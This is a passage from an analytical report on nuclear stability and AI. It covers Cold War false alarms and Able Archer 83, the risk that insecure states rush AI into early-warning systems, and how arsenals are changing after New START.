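If the model's score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out passage mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling that low. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any such plan, and the model apparently had no link to military operations.

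A score of this kind is a poor guide to whether a state could retaliate. If the score was a simple ratio of Soviet to American power, a 10 per cent rise in American power would have lowered a Soviet score of 45 to about 41, even if every Soviet missile was as hard to destroy as before. The Board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

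The spies' reports could also increase the fear. None of the political officers working on RYaN in the KGB's London station believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent Moscow what it asked for. In March 1984 the station sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised another report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. Because these reports usually lacked context and sources, they seemed to confirm what headquarters already feared, and it asked for more. American agencies may have made this worse. The FBI noted that some double agents had handed over material that could be read as evidence of plans for a first strike.

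Watching more indicators makes false alarms more likely unless someone also counts how often those indicators appear in normal times. The KGB and its allies eventually settled on 292 indicators. Suppose each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any fortnight. Stations would have about 15 warning signs to report every fortnight, even if nobody was preparing for war.

Miles doubts that RYaN could have caused a panic in 1983. Documents from East Germany and other former Soviet allies show that officials were still arguing over the indicators and did not settle the list until 1986. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made. The accounts may partly describe different things, since the Board's figures come from a model of national power and Miles's documents mostly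 concern a system for analysing warning signs. But the newspaper and blood-donor reports date from 1984, so they are evidence that collecting indicators could feed fear, not that it had done so by November 1983.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated a mass launch of American missiles. Oko's satellites, in service for about a year, were among the improvements meant to give Soviet leaders more time. They could provide at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided immediately that the alarm was false. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war not once* credits Petrov with breaking protocol by not informing his superiors. Miles instead writes that the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion straight away.

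Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack, because frightened commanders would have questioned such a quick dismissal. It may also show that they distrusted their new equipment, which would have made the alarm easier to dismiss even if they feared an attack. A false alarm from an AI warning system with a long record of accuracy could be more dangerous, because the officer on watch would have less reason to doubt it.

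*Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes a system that let American officers compare different versions of the data. Duty officers at some command centres had two sets of displays, one showing direct data from some of the sensors and the other showing an analysis of all the data by NORAD, the North American air defence command. If there was any sign of a threat, four centres held a conference call. Software that merged all the data into one assessment might be faster, but officers could lose the ability to notice a mistake by comparing the two versions.

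### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year they used new message formats and moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to general alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Two months earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

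The Advisory Board called the Warsaw Pact's military reaction "unparalleled in scale". Helicopters took nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November, the air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions. Some units kept aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. The Board concluded that at least some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack launched under cover of the exercise.

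Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of the alert but chose not to have American forces match it. In a 1989 memo, he described an alert by the Soviet 4th Air Army that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The State Department published the memo in 2021 but later deleted it from its official history, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

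Miles argues that the story of a near-war is a myth. Much of it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, and nobody has found the alarming telegram he described. Soviet-bloc intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and thought they would recognise a real order to launch. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters, and several senior officials later denied that the exercise had alarmed them. Miles writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. That timing would be hard to explain if anyone thought the exercise was hiding an attack. The Board, however, says the alert ended on 11 November.

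Some of the same testimony supports both sides. Viktor Yesin, a Soviet missile officer, said in one interview that nuclear forces had gone on "combat alert" and in another that commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. In 1981 Andropov told East Germany's security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was unwilling to start one.

The evidence that the Soviet Union feared an attack in general is stronger than the evidence that it believed one was imminent. American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed Soviet statements about the danger of war as propaganda. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, thought the fears were more likely genuine. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a 1995 study which found that American analysts had understated Moscow's fear of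 a first strike.

The evidence favors Miles's view that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering an attack. Even the National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, found no evidence of an imminent launch. But the situation could have been dangerous even if the leaders were calm, because Soviet units had taken nuclear weapons out of storage and an American commander could have responded by raising the alert. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA accepted that another officer might have recommended this, with possibly "serious escalatory consequences".

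### What carries over to AI

Soviet leaders reacted before the capabilities they feared had been proved, or in some cases built. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in December 1983, after Moscow had changed its alliance agreement, submarine readiness and intelligence priorities. SDI was also only beginning. Warsaw Pact sources put the Pershing II's range at 2,500 kilometres. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases. A government could make similar mistakes about AI, especially if it relied on a rival's ambitious announcements.

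Technology was only part of what alarmed the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration was openly hostile, and American aircraft practised bombing runs over Soviet-held islands. The same missiles might have caused much less alarm under a friendlier American government, so the case cannot show how a state would react to better technology alone.

Moscow could also observe most of what it feared. It could count missiles, track where they were deployed and estimate their range. In 1985 it moved a reserve command post for its rocket forces from Smolensk to Orenburg, out of the Pershing II's range. Software that helps find launchers is much harder to observe, and a state can't escape it by moving its forces farther away.

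By early 1985 the fear of a surprise attack was fading. No attack had come, and two of the officials who had seemed most worried about one had left the scene. Ogarkov had lost his post, and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had died. The worry about American technology lasted longer. By late 1984 the KGB was giving intelligence on scientific and technical advances the same priority as RYaN, because it feared an American weapons breakthrough that the Soviet Union could not match.

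## Would an insecure state race to catch up in AI?

A state that fears a rival will make a breakthrough in AI, as the KGB feared the United States would in weapons, can try to catch up before that happens. In practice, this means adopting AI in early warning, surveillance, conventional weapons, and the software that advises commanders.

Boulanin and colleagues call competition in AI a capability race rather than an arms race. Cold War rivals competed over the number of their weapons and over physical qualities such as range, speed and accuracy. AI is not itself a weapon, and states compete for the skilled people, large amounts of good data and computing power needed to build it. Outside China, the leaders are mostly private companies that no government controls. It is much harder for a state to judge whether it has enough AI than whether it has enough missiles, because it can count its rival's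 missiles.

### Why catching up appeals

A weaker state's own AI might help it detect an attack sooner or better protect its command networks. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that this could even improve stability by reducing the imbalance between the two sides.

Fear of falling behind permanently may be a stronger motive. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) contrasts AI with earlier arms races in which the weaker side could still compete. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet it fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Leaders seem to believe that being second in AI would not be safe, because the side that pulls ahead might stay ahead forever.

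This belief is only partly right for nuclear deterrence. A state can retaliate without matching its rival's AI if enough of its weapons and communications survive an attack. Bunkers or more launchers may protect those more cheaply than AI would. A state could spend heavily on AI and remain as vulnerable as before.

### How haste could lead to a nuclear crisis

Boulanin and colleagues worry most about states adopting AI before it is ready. A government that believes it is falling behind has a reason to accept weaker tests so that a system enters service sooner, leaving faults that longer testing would have caught. Even if the system has nothing to do with launching missiles, a simple error could be disastrous if its output reaches the people who decide on nuclear use.

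Suppose an air force buys software that sorts radar tracks into airliners, drones and cruise missiles, and cuts the trials short because a rival already has something similar. During a border clash, the software labels a group of drones as cruise missiles heading for the capital. Air-defence officers pass this on to the nuclear commanders, who receive it as a report of an attack on the leadership. The commanders may not use AI in their own command post, and may not know that the report came from software.

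The faults that matter most here are rare, so they take the longest to find. If false alarms occur at random, a system that has run for T years without one could have a true rate of up to about 3/T a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After one year without a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as three a year. Showing that the rate is below one a decade would take about 30 years without a false alarm. No armed force will wait that long, so engineers have to rely partly on simulated tests, and a state in a hurry may run fewer of them.

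Insecurity can also affect how sensitive a state makes its attack-warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but gives more false alarms. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first few minutes of an attack has good reason to choose the more sensitive setting. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that fear of missing a fast, precise and stealthy strike could itself push states to adopt AI faster and more widely.

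### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

A machine-learning system learns from examples. Satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so a system can learn what a launch looks like. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so designers have to simulate one. A system can do very well on simulated attacks and still fail on an event that nobody thought to simulate.

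The problem is worse for a system meant to predict an attack from intelligence reports, before any missile is launched. Participants in the SIPRI workshops pointed out that its designers would have only war games to learn from and might build in their own country's assumptions about how the enemy behaves. The KGB's computer model, reportedly based on the Second World War, had a similar weakness.

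An adversary could mislead a warning algorithm by spoofing or poisoning it. Spoofing means feeding its sensors false signals, for instance with decoys that produce the pattern it has learned to treat as a missile. Poisoning means corrupting its training data, for instance by labeling a certain flight path as harmless so that the algorithm ignores missiles that follow it. Su and colleagues warn that such tampering could be hard to notice, because even the designers often cannot explain how a complex model reached its conclusion. A rival might do this as sabotage, but so could a third party that wanted a war. Boulanin and colleagues add that operators might struggle to tell an ordinary breakdown from an attack, and in a crisis they might assume it was an attack.

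The main protection against false alarms is to check one warning system against another. A Russian expert at a SIPRI workshop said that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert therefore never rely on a single type of sensor. Boulanin and colleagues infer that such states would probably combine several warning systems, each with its own algorithm and training data.

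Training two warning systems on separate data can make them less likely to give false alarms at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each gives one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If their errors are independent, their false alarms will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But if both learned from the same simulation, and one false alarm in a hundred comes from a flaw in it that affects both at once, they will confirm each other's false alarm about once a century.

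Other workshop participants doubted that every state would take this much care. An insecure state might lack the money for several independent systems, or might not want to wait for them. These participants repeatedly gave North Korea as an example.

### Three periods of trust

How dangerous a hurried system is also depends on how much its users trust it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a new technology:

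| Period | What users believe | Dominant error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The system is better than it really is | Accepting a wrong output, such as a false alarm | Crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted faulty identification and hit friendly aircraft in 2003 |
| Distrust | The system is worse than it really is | Rejecting or failing to adopt something that works | Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones |
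| Calibration | The system is about as good as it really is | Neither error dominates | Users have learned from experience when to rely on the system |

Racing is most dangerous in the first period, because the enthusiasm that makes a government want the system also makes its officers less likely to check it. Experiments on automation bias support the concern that officers will check less. In the second period, distrust might lead an armed force to ignore an algorithm that could have exposed a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a little distrust may be useful in missile warning because it keeps people looking for mistakes.

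Horowitz expects the most trouble if AI improves at a moderate pace, when it is impressive enough to field but still has serious faults. If it improves very quickly, armed forces may get reliable systems before they have had many accidents with bad ones. If it improves very slowly, they will probably see that it isn't ready.

The model is persuasive for weapons that armed forces use often, but nuclear warning may never reach the third period. Drone crews find out within minutes whether the software identified a target correctly. Warning officers see many harmless launches but may never see a real attack, so they can learn how often the system gives false alarms but not how often it would miss an attack. Each major software update could also make their past experience less relevant. Horowitz recommends training, which can help, but it relies on the same simulations as the algorithm.

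### What the nuclear-armed states are doing

Russia is introducing AI quickly in its war against Ukraine. In December 2025 the defence minister set a September 2026 deadline for introducing Svod, a set of digital services that share battlefield information, in all six of Russia's force groupings. A deputy minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, said that all six were using it to some extent by then, after a trial in one grouping the year before, according to Sotak (2026), in *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*. Shcherbinin stressed that Svod provides information and does not command troops, but *Face à l'Ukraine, la Russie mise sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Amoussou, 2026) describes another system, based on a large language model, that now gives recommendations to Russian command bodies. Russia is also testing some AI for battlefield decisions in combat, according to RIA Novosti's *В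 Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026).

Some Russians describe this work as catching up. In Sputnik International's *Russian Military's AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO's Experiments* (2026), a military analyst presents a new Russian centre for training drone AI as a response to Western systems tested in Ukraine and Iran. One commentator in state media is weak evidence of what the government thinks.

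The known uses of AI around Russia's nuclear forces are more limited. Boulanin and colleagues reported in 2020 that robots and drones helped guard mobile Yars missiles against saboteurs. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would have to steer itself because radio signals cannot reach it at depth.

China's armed forces want AI to speed up attacks, coordinate swarms of drones and combine data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published, none of which was for AI in nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, but a military would probably not advertise its most secret nuclear projects, and a warning algorithm might not count as a "nuclear decision". China is also building an early-warning network of satellites and radars, including radars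 meant to detect stealth aircraft. Su and colleagues say nobody has yet directly linked AI to this work.

In its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster.

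AI would have helped less than it might seem, though the incentive is understandable. An algorithm could have identified the missile and its likely target sooner, but radar tracking would not have revealed the type of warhead. Even a perfect system would have left Pakistan's leaders less than a minute to respond. Pakistan may still buy such a system because its leaders remember how little time they had.

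India has reportedly been negotiating to buy a long-range warning radar from Russia, though it too has no known AI component. The evidence on North Korea is the thinnest. Su and colleagues found no clear official North Korean position on AI and nuclear weapons, and Boulanin and colleagues could not establish what the country's AI and robotics could do.

So these states are adopting AI mainly for conventional war, as far as outsiders can tell. The same is true of the United States. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the United States is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon uses some AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers.

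### Who can afford to race?

China is the only one of these five states that can compete with the United States in computing power, and it is far behind. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion and should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

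The bottleneck is chips. AI processors need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, a gap that should shrink to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's chips also do more computing with each gigabyte of memory, and this advantage should grow from nearly three times in 2026 to nine times in 2028. Multiplying the two figures suggests Nvidia will still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, down from roughly 200 times in 2026.

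Looser American export controls could narrow the gap sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028.

These figures show who can train the largest models, but they are much less useful for judging who can field AI too early. Software that sorts radar tracks or satellite images needs a tiny fraction of this computing power, and a government can download a published language model and adapt it. So a state with no chance of matching its rival can still put badly tested AI into service.

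Lacking advanced equipment protects poorer states from some mistakes. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2020 that India, Pakistan and North Korea reportedly had no early-warning systems and did not keep nuclear weapons deployed for immediate use, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 seemed unlikely there outside a deep crisis or a war. The danger would grow if these states bought warning radars and satellites and added AI to them before their officers had much experience with the equipment or with AI.

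### Why states might be careful anyway

Armed forces test new equipment thoroughly and are unusually cautious about nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, the difficulty of proving that AI systems are safe is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting them. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear forces need AI less than conventional forces do. In Iran, American forces had to find and strike thousands of targets, many of them moving, and then check whether the strikes had hit. Nuclear targets, by contrast, tend to be large and fixed, and planners usually choose them long in advance.

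Leaders also know the risks. In October 2026 President Vladimir Putin recalled Stanislav Petrov's 1983 decision to dismiss a missile warning as a false alarm, and said an algorithm would have treated the same data as grounds for retaliation, as Telyashev (2026) reports in *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК*. In the same speech, however, Putin said AI decisions would become more important in defence.

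Good AI could make nuclear war less likely. If an algorithm recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to ask questions and might reason more carefully. It could also compare data from many sensors and show that only one of them had registered an apparent attack. If a president has ten minutes and the staff need five of them to assess the warning, cutting the assessment to one minute would leave nine minutes for the decision instead of five.

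Leaders may not keep the extra time, because the faster pace of a war fought with AI could use it up. Boulanin and colleagues expect this time pressure to increase demand for automation. According to AI Frontiers, manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance to avoid sensors, could also leave leaders with less than ten minutes.

The case for caution is convincing for the core of an established nuclear force, where officials expect long testing and several independent checks. It is weaker for the conventional radars, drones and intelligence software around that core, where states are adopting AI quickly. A mistake in those systems could still reach the people deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

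## Would an insecure state build more or different nuclear weapons?

A state that cannot keep up with a rival's AI may build more nuclear weapons instead, since it already has the designs, factories and trained crews. North Korea, for example, has probably assembled about 60 warheads but has enough fissile material for at least 90, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda 2026). Boulanin and colleagues suggest that building more weapons could also tempt India and Pakistan.

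An insecure state could add warheads and launchers, make its forces harder to find or intercept, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Some of these choices would alarm the rival much more than others.

### What extra launchers achieve

The state in the earlier example has 100 launchers carrying one warhead each. Suppose its rival has a 90 per cent chance of locating each launcher in time, a 90 per cent chance of destroying one it has located, and a 30 per cent chance of intercepting each warhead. After a first strike by the rival, about 13 of the state's warheads would get through. To deliver 20, the state would need 20 / (0.19 × 0.7), or about 151 launchers.

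The rival will also consider what those launchers could do if the state fired first, while all of them were still intact. The table compares several ways of improving the force.

| Force | Warheads that arrive if the rival strikes first | Warheads that arrive if the state strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 launchers | 13 | 70 |
| 151 launchers | 20 | 106 |
| 100 launchers with two warheads each | 27 | 140 |
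| 100 launchers that are harder to find (79 per cent chance instead of 90) | 20 | 70 |
| 100 launchers with warheads that nothing can intercept | 19 | 100 |

The 51 extra launchers add about 7 warheads to the state's retaliation but 36 to its first strike. The state may want the launchers only for retaliation, but its rival has to plan for the larger first strike.

The rival might respond by improving its missile defences. If it raised its chance of intercepting each warhead from 30 to about 54 per cent, the state's 151 launchers would again deliver only 13 warheads in retaliation, and the state would need almost 230 launchers to get back to 20. The two sides can keep responding to each other in this way even if neither wants to strike first.

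The calculation probably understates the value of building more launchers, because it assumes that the attacker has enough weapons for every new one. Geist and Lohn estimate three to five submarine-launched warheads per mobile launcher, so the attacker would need another 153 to 255 warheads for 51 more launchers. But the attacker could respond by enlarging its arsenal.

Putting several warheads on each missile is often cheaper than building more missiles. Strategists call these warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), because each can hit a different target. They can make it more attractive to strike first in a crisis. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, a state that fired all its missiles would destroy only 50 of its rival's silos and have nothing left. With ten per missile,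 either state could destroy all 100 of the other's silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve.

### Weapons that are harder to find or intercept

In the table, better concealment strengthens retaliation as much as 51 extra launchers would, without strengthening a first strike. Better penetration of defences helps retaliation slightly less, because only 19 launchers survive to fire, and it also strengthens a first strike. A state that wants to protect itself without alarming its rival should therefore prefer concealment. But it may not know whether the rival's sensors or interceptors are the bigger threat, so it may invest in countering both.

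China and Russia have developed hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket carries the vehicle to the edge of space. The vehicle then glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound, changing course so that defences cannot easily predict its path. According to Boulanin and colleagues, analysts see these vehicles as a response to American missile defence and to Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for fast, long-range non-nuclear attack.

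Some weapons that help a state retaliate could also help it launch a surprise attack. In 2021 China tested a glide vehicle as part of a possible system that would put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down from an unexpected direction, avoiding early-warning sensors. That would help a retaliatory warhead get past defences, but it might also let a first strike arrive with less warning. Submarines are hard to find, which helps them survive to retaliate, but their missiles can also arrive much sooner than land-based ones if the submarines fire from close to the enemy's coast.

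A state can also respond to a new threat without building anything, as Russia did when it spread its bombers across more bases after Ukraine's drone attack in June 2025. Russia had about 67 nuclear-capable strategic bombers before the attack. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, found from satellite images that the attack destroyed seven of them. It reportedly damaged another. Spreading out the remaining bombers was much quicker than replacing the lost aircraft. By early January 2026, Russia's aircraft industry had delivered only two of the four modernised Tu-160 bombers due in 2025.

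### Poseidon and Burevestnik

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons intended, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Putin's wonder weapons*, to defeat American missile defences. Two of them, Poseidon and Burevestnik, run on nuclear power.

Poseidon is a torpedo about 20 metres long. Russian television revealed the project in November 2015, possibly on purpose, and gave it a range of more than 10,000 kilometres (Kashin 2017, *Russian Perspectives on the Third Offset Strategy*). Underwater trials began in December 2018. Russia apparently aborted a test in November 2022, and Putin announced a successful one in October 2025. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe the weapon was operational by March 2026.

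The Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026, according to ifeng's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进* (2026), which relays comments military experts made to the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The experts expect the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030. Russia originally planned to deliver the submarine in 2021.

Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine that could let it fly for many hours and go around defences. Russia says it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025, an average of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. Nearly a dozen earlier tests failed. One missile sank at sea, and five scientists and two soldiers died in an attempt to recover it. Putin also claimed a successful test in 2023, but many Western experts were sceptical about the missile, according to the Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered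 missile with global range, Putin says* (2023).

Kristensen and Korda think Burevestnik is probably several years from deployment. By March 2026, Russia had finished only four of nine suspected launcher garages at the missile's likely base. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»* that ships and aircraft gathered near the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in August 2026, presumably to monitor more tests.

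An uncrewed underwater weapon appeals to an insecure state mainly because it can stay at sea for a long time. One expert told Izvestia that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and start moving when it received a signal. A rival planning a disarming strike would have to find the weapon as well as every submarine.

Poseidon's limited speed should make it less frightening as a first-strike weapon. The experts believe it can travel at 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, so it would take three to four days to cover 10,000 kilometres. It could not hit missile silos by surprise, or reach inland ones. But if it were already near a coast, it could hit a port or a coastal capital much sooner.

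The disadvantage is a loss of human control. A Poseidon might still be travelling days after a ceasefire, and it would be hard to contact at depth. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, but it lands within about half an hour of launch. If a state left armed Poseidons at sea in peacetime, nobody would be aboard to notice a fault or a forged order. Recovering one that broke down could also be dangerous, as the Burevestnik accident suggests.

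Russia could avoid most of these problems by keeping Poseidon aboard a crewed submarine until it decided to use the weapon, but it would then lose much of the extra endurance. Boulanin and colleagues report that American military leaders have repeatedly opposed putting nuclear weapons on autonomous vehicles. Their opposition makes sense for a country whose crewed submarines are already hard to find. A state with a few noisy submarines has more to gain from such vehicles, but it may have less experience building reliable ones.

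### Arsenals after New START

SIPRI estimates that the world had 9,745 usable nuclear warheads in January 2026, 131 more than a year earlier. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
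| China | 600 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 |

Russia accounts for 91 of the extra warheads, but most of that increase comes from a revised estimate of its shorter-range weapons. In March 2026 US Strategic Command said Russia had about 4,600 warheads, the first time in more than three decades that the American government had published such a figure. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, also estimates 4,400, but the two estimates of 4,400 are not independent because Kristensen and Korda lead both counts.

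China, India and North Korea added the other 40 warheads. The number of usable warheads has risen for nine years in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total including retired warheads is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons. France plans to enlarge its stockpile, and in 2021 the United Kingdom raised its limit from 225 warheads to 260.

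Russia and the United States could expand their deployed forces faster than any other country, because both have many warheads in storage. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. It also required them to exchange data, which Russia stopped doing after Putin suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year, but the United States rejected the offer, and an American official called the treaty a "bad deal".

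Russia has said it will keep to the limits for now. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that if it abandoned them, it could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent. It could arm bombers within hours or days, but loading more warheads onto submarines could take months, and changing the load on every land-based missile could take years. Without the treaty's data exchanges, the other side would find it harder to judge how many weapons Russia had added, and might overestimate the number.

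Building new missiles takes much longer. Russia's Sarmat heavy missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and the American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. A rival's software may therefore improve faster than an insecure state can build missiles in response. Stored warheads would then be valuable because they can be deployed quickly, and a state without them could be pushed to change its doctrine or alert status instead.

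### Was Russia reacting to American technology?

Boulanin and colleagues' main example of a state turning to nuclear weapons in response to AI is Russia's reaction to the Third Offset Strategy. The US Department of Defense launched this strategy in 2014 to preserve its military advantage through technologies such as robotics and AI. The First Offset, in the 1950s, used nuclear weapons to compensate for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces, and the second, in the 1970s, relied on precision weapons and stealth aircraft.

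SIPRI's example comes from *Countering the U.S. Third Offset Strategy*, a 2017 RSIS report by the Russian defence analyst Vasily Kashin and by Michael Raska. They describe Russia as "countering the Third Offset Strategy with the First Offset Strategy" (quoted in The National Interest's *Russia's Master Plan to Crush the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy*). They mean that Russia was giving priority to a wide range of strategic and tactical nuclear weapons.

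Kashin's own research brief from the same period makes the weaker claim that Russia had not yet taken any measures primarily in response to the Third Offset. Some of the technologies behind the strategy had prompted Russian responses years earlier, and Russia had been investing heavily in strategic and tactical nuclear weapons since the late 1990s. Putin said in 2004 that the aim was to make any missile defence useless. Russian experts worried that American breakthroughs could weaken Russia's nuclear deterrent, but they expected the most important breakthroughs in cyberwarfare and hypersonic vehicles. AI was only one of several technologies they were watching.

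Later warhead numbers also give little evidence of a tactical nuclear build-up. In 2020 US Strategic Command predicted a large increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which had not happened by March 2026. Russia was adding launchers that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, but the US State Department saw no sign of a large increase in the warheads for them. The war in Ukraine may have slowed Russia's nuclear modernisation by taking up industrial capacity, so its priorities in practice may differ from its rhetoric.

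Kristensen and colleagues give several motives for Russia's programme: parity with the United States, national prestige, weak conventional forces, and a long-held fear that American missile defences will one day undermine its ability to retaliate. The last two fit the idea that an insecure state builds nuclear weapons to offset a rival's technology, but they are not evidence that AI was the cause.

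The same researchers nevertheless write that Russia's modernisation and nuclear threats contributed to decisions in France, the United Kingdom and the United States to increase their arsenals. These countries have responded to Russia's programme as a threat, though Russia may regard it as protection.

### Why is China expanding?

China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US Department of Defense says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Kristensen and Korda expect China's arsenal to keep growing over the next decade, though it should remain much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

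China has good reason to doubt that its older, smaller force would survive an attack. CSIS estimates that even in the 2030s, an American first strike might leave China with fewer than 30 working warheads on land. Boulanin and colleagues found that Chinese specialists worried about fast, precise conventional attacks on China's command system and about AI helping an enemy find Chinese submarines. At the SIPRI workshops, several experts argued that more accurate American weapons and better missile defences could push other countries towards more offensive nuclear postures.

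Not all Chinese analysts see American technology as a reason to compete. According to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, some considered the strategy a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or a hoax to hide American weaknesses. Others thought the United States was genuinely seeking technological superiority. Those who suspected a trap had a reason not to build up in response.

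Fear of a disarming strike is not the only plausible explanation for the expansion:

- **Status.** China's leaders may want an arsenal that suits a great power. China showed several nuclear systems for the first time at a parade in September 2025, but a state that wanted to deter an attack might do the same.
- **Bureaucracy.** The rocket force, navy and air force are all getting new nuclear weapons, as might happen if each lobbied for a share. Some of the programmes are also old. China has been pursuing submarine-based nuclear weapons since the early 1980s.
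- **Conventional war plans.** A stronger nuclear force could discourage the United States from making nuclear threats during a war over Taiwan. China is also adding DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and are suited to a regional war.

These motives can reinforce one another. A commander who wants more missiles can point to American missile defences, and a leader who wants status may find that argument convincing.

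China's current arsenal is poorly suited to a disarming strike on the United States. Using two warheads against each of the 400 American missile silos would take 800, and China has about 620, most of them in storage. It seems to have put fewer MIRVs on its missiles than it could have, and probably none on those in the new silo fields. But American planners also have to consider how large the force will become.

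The silos are ambiguous evidence that a state is reacting to AI. A state that expected AI to expose its mobile launchers might build silos because they don't rely on hiding to survive, and an attacker would have to use warheads on each one. But a state might also build them because it feared accurate missiles or better missile defences, or because it wanted to be able to launch quickly.

Kristensen and Korda list ageing weapons, lobbying and the lack of arms control treaties among the drivers of nuclear modernisation around the world. They think the most important driver may be the desire to keep a secure second strike as rivals improve their attack and defence capabilities. They do not name AI as a driver, and they assume its main uses in nuclear command systems are support tasks such as maintenance and training.

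AI could still become part of the reason a state builds more or different nuclear weapons, even if officials don't mention it. It can improve the sensors, precision weapons and missile defences that Russia and China already worry about. A government can point to an interceptor site much more easily than to an algorithm, so it may keep blaming missile defence even if it increasingly fears the software that makes the defence work.

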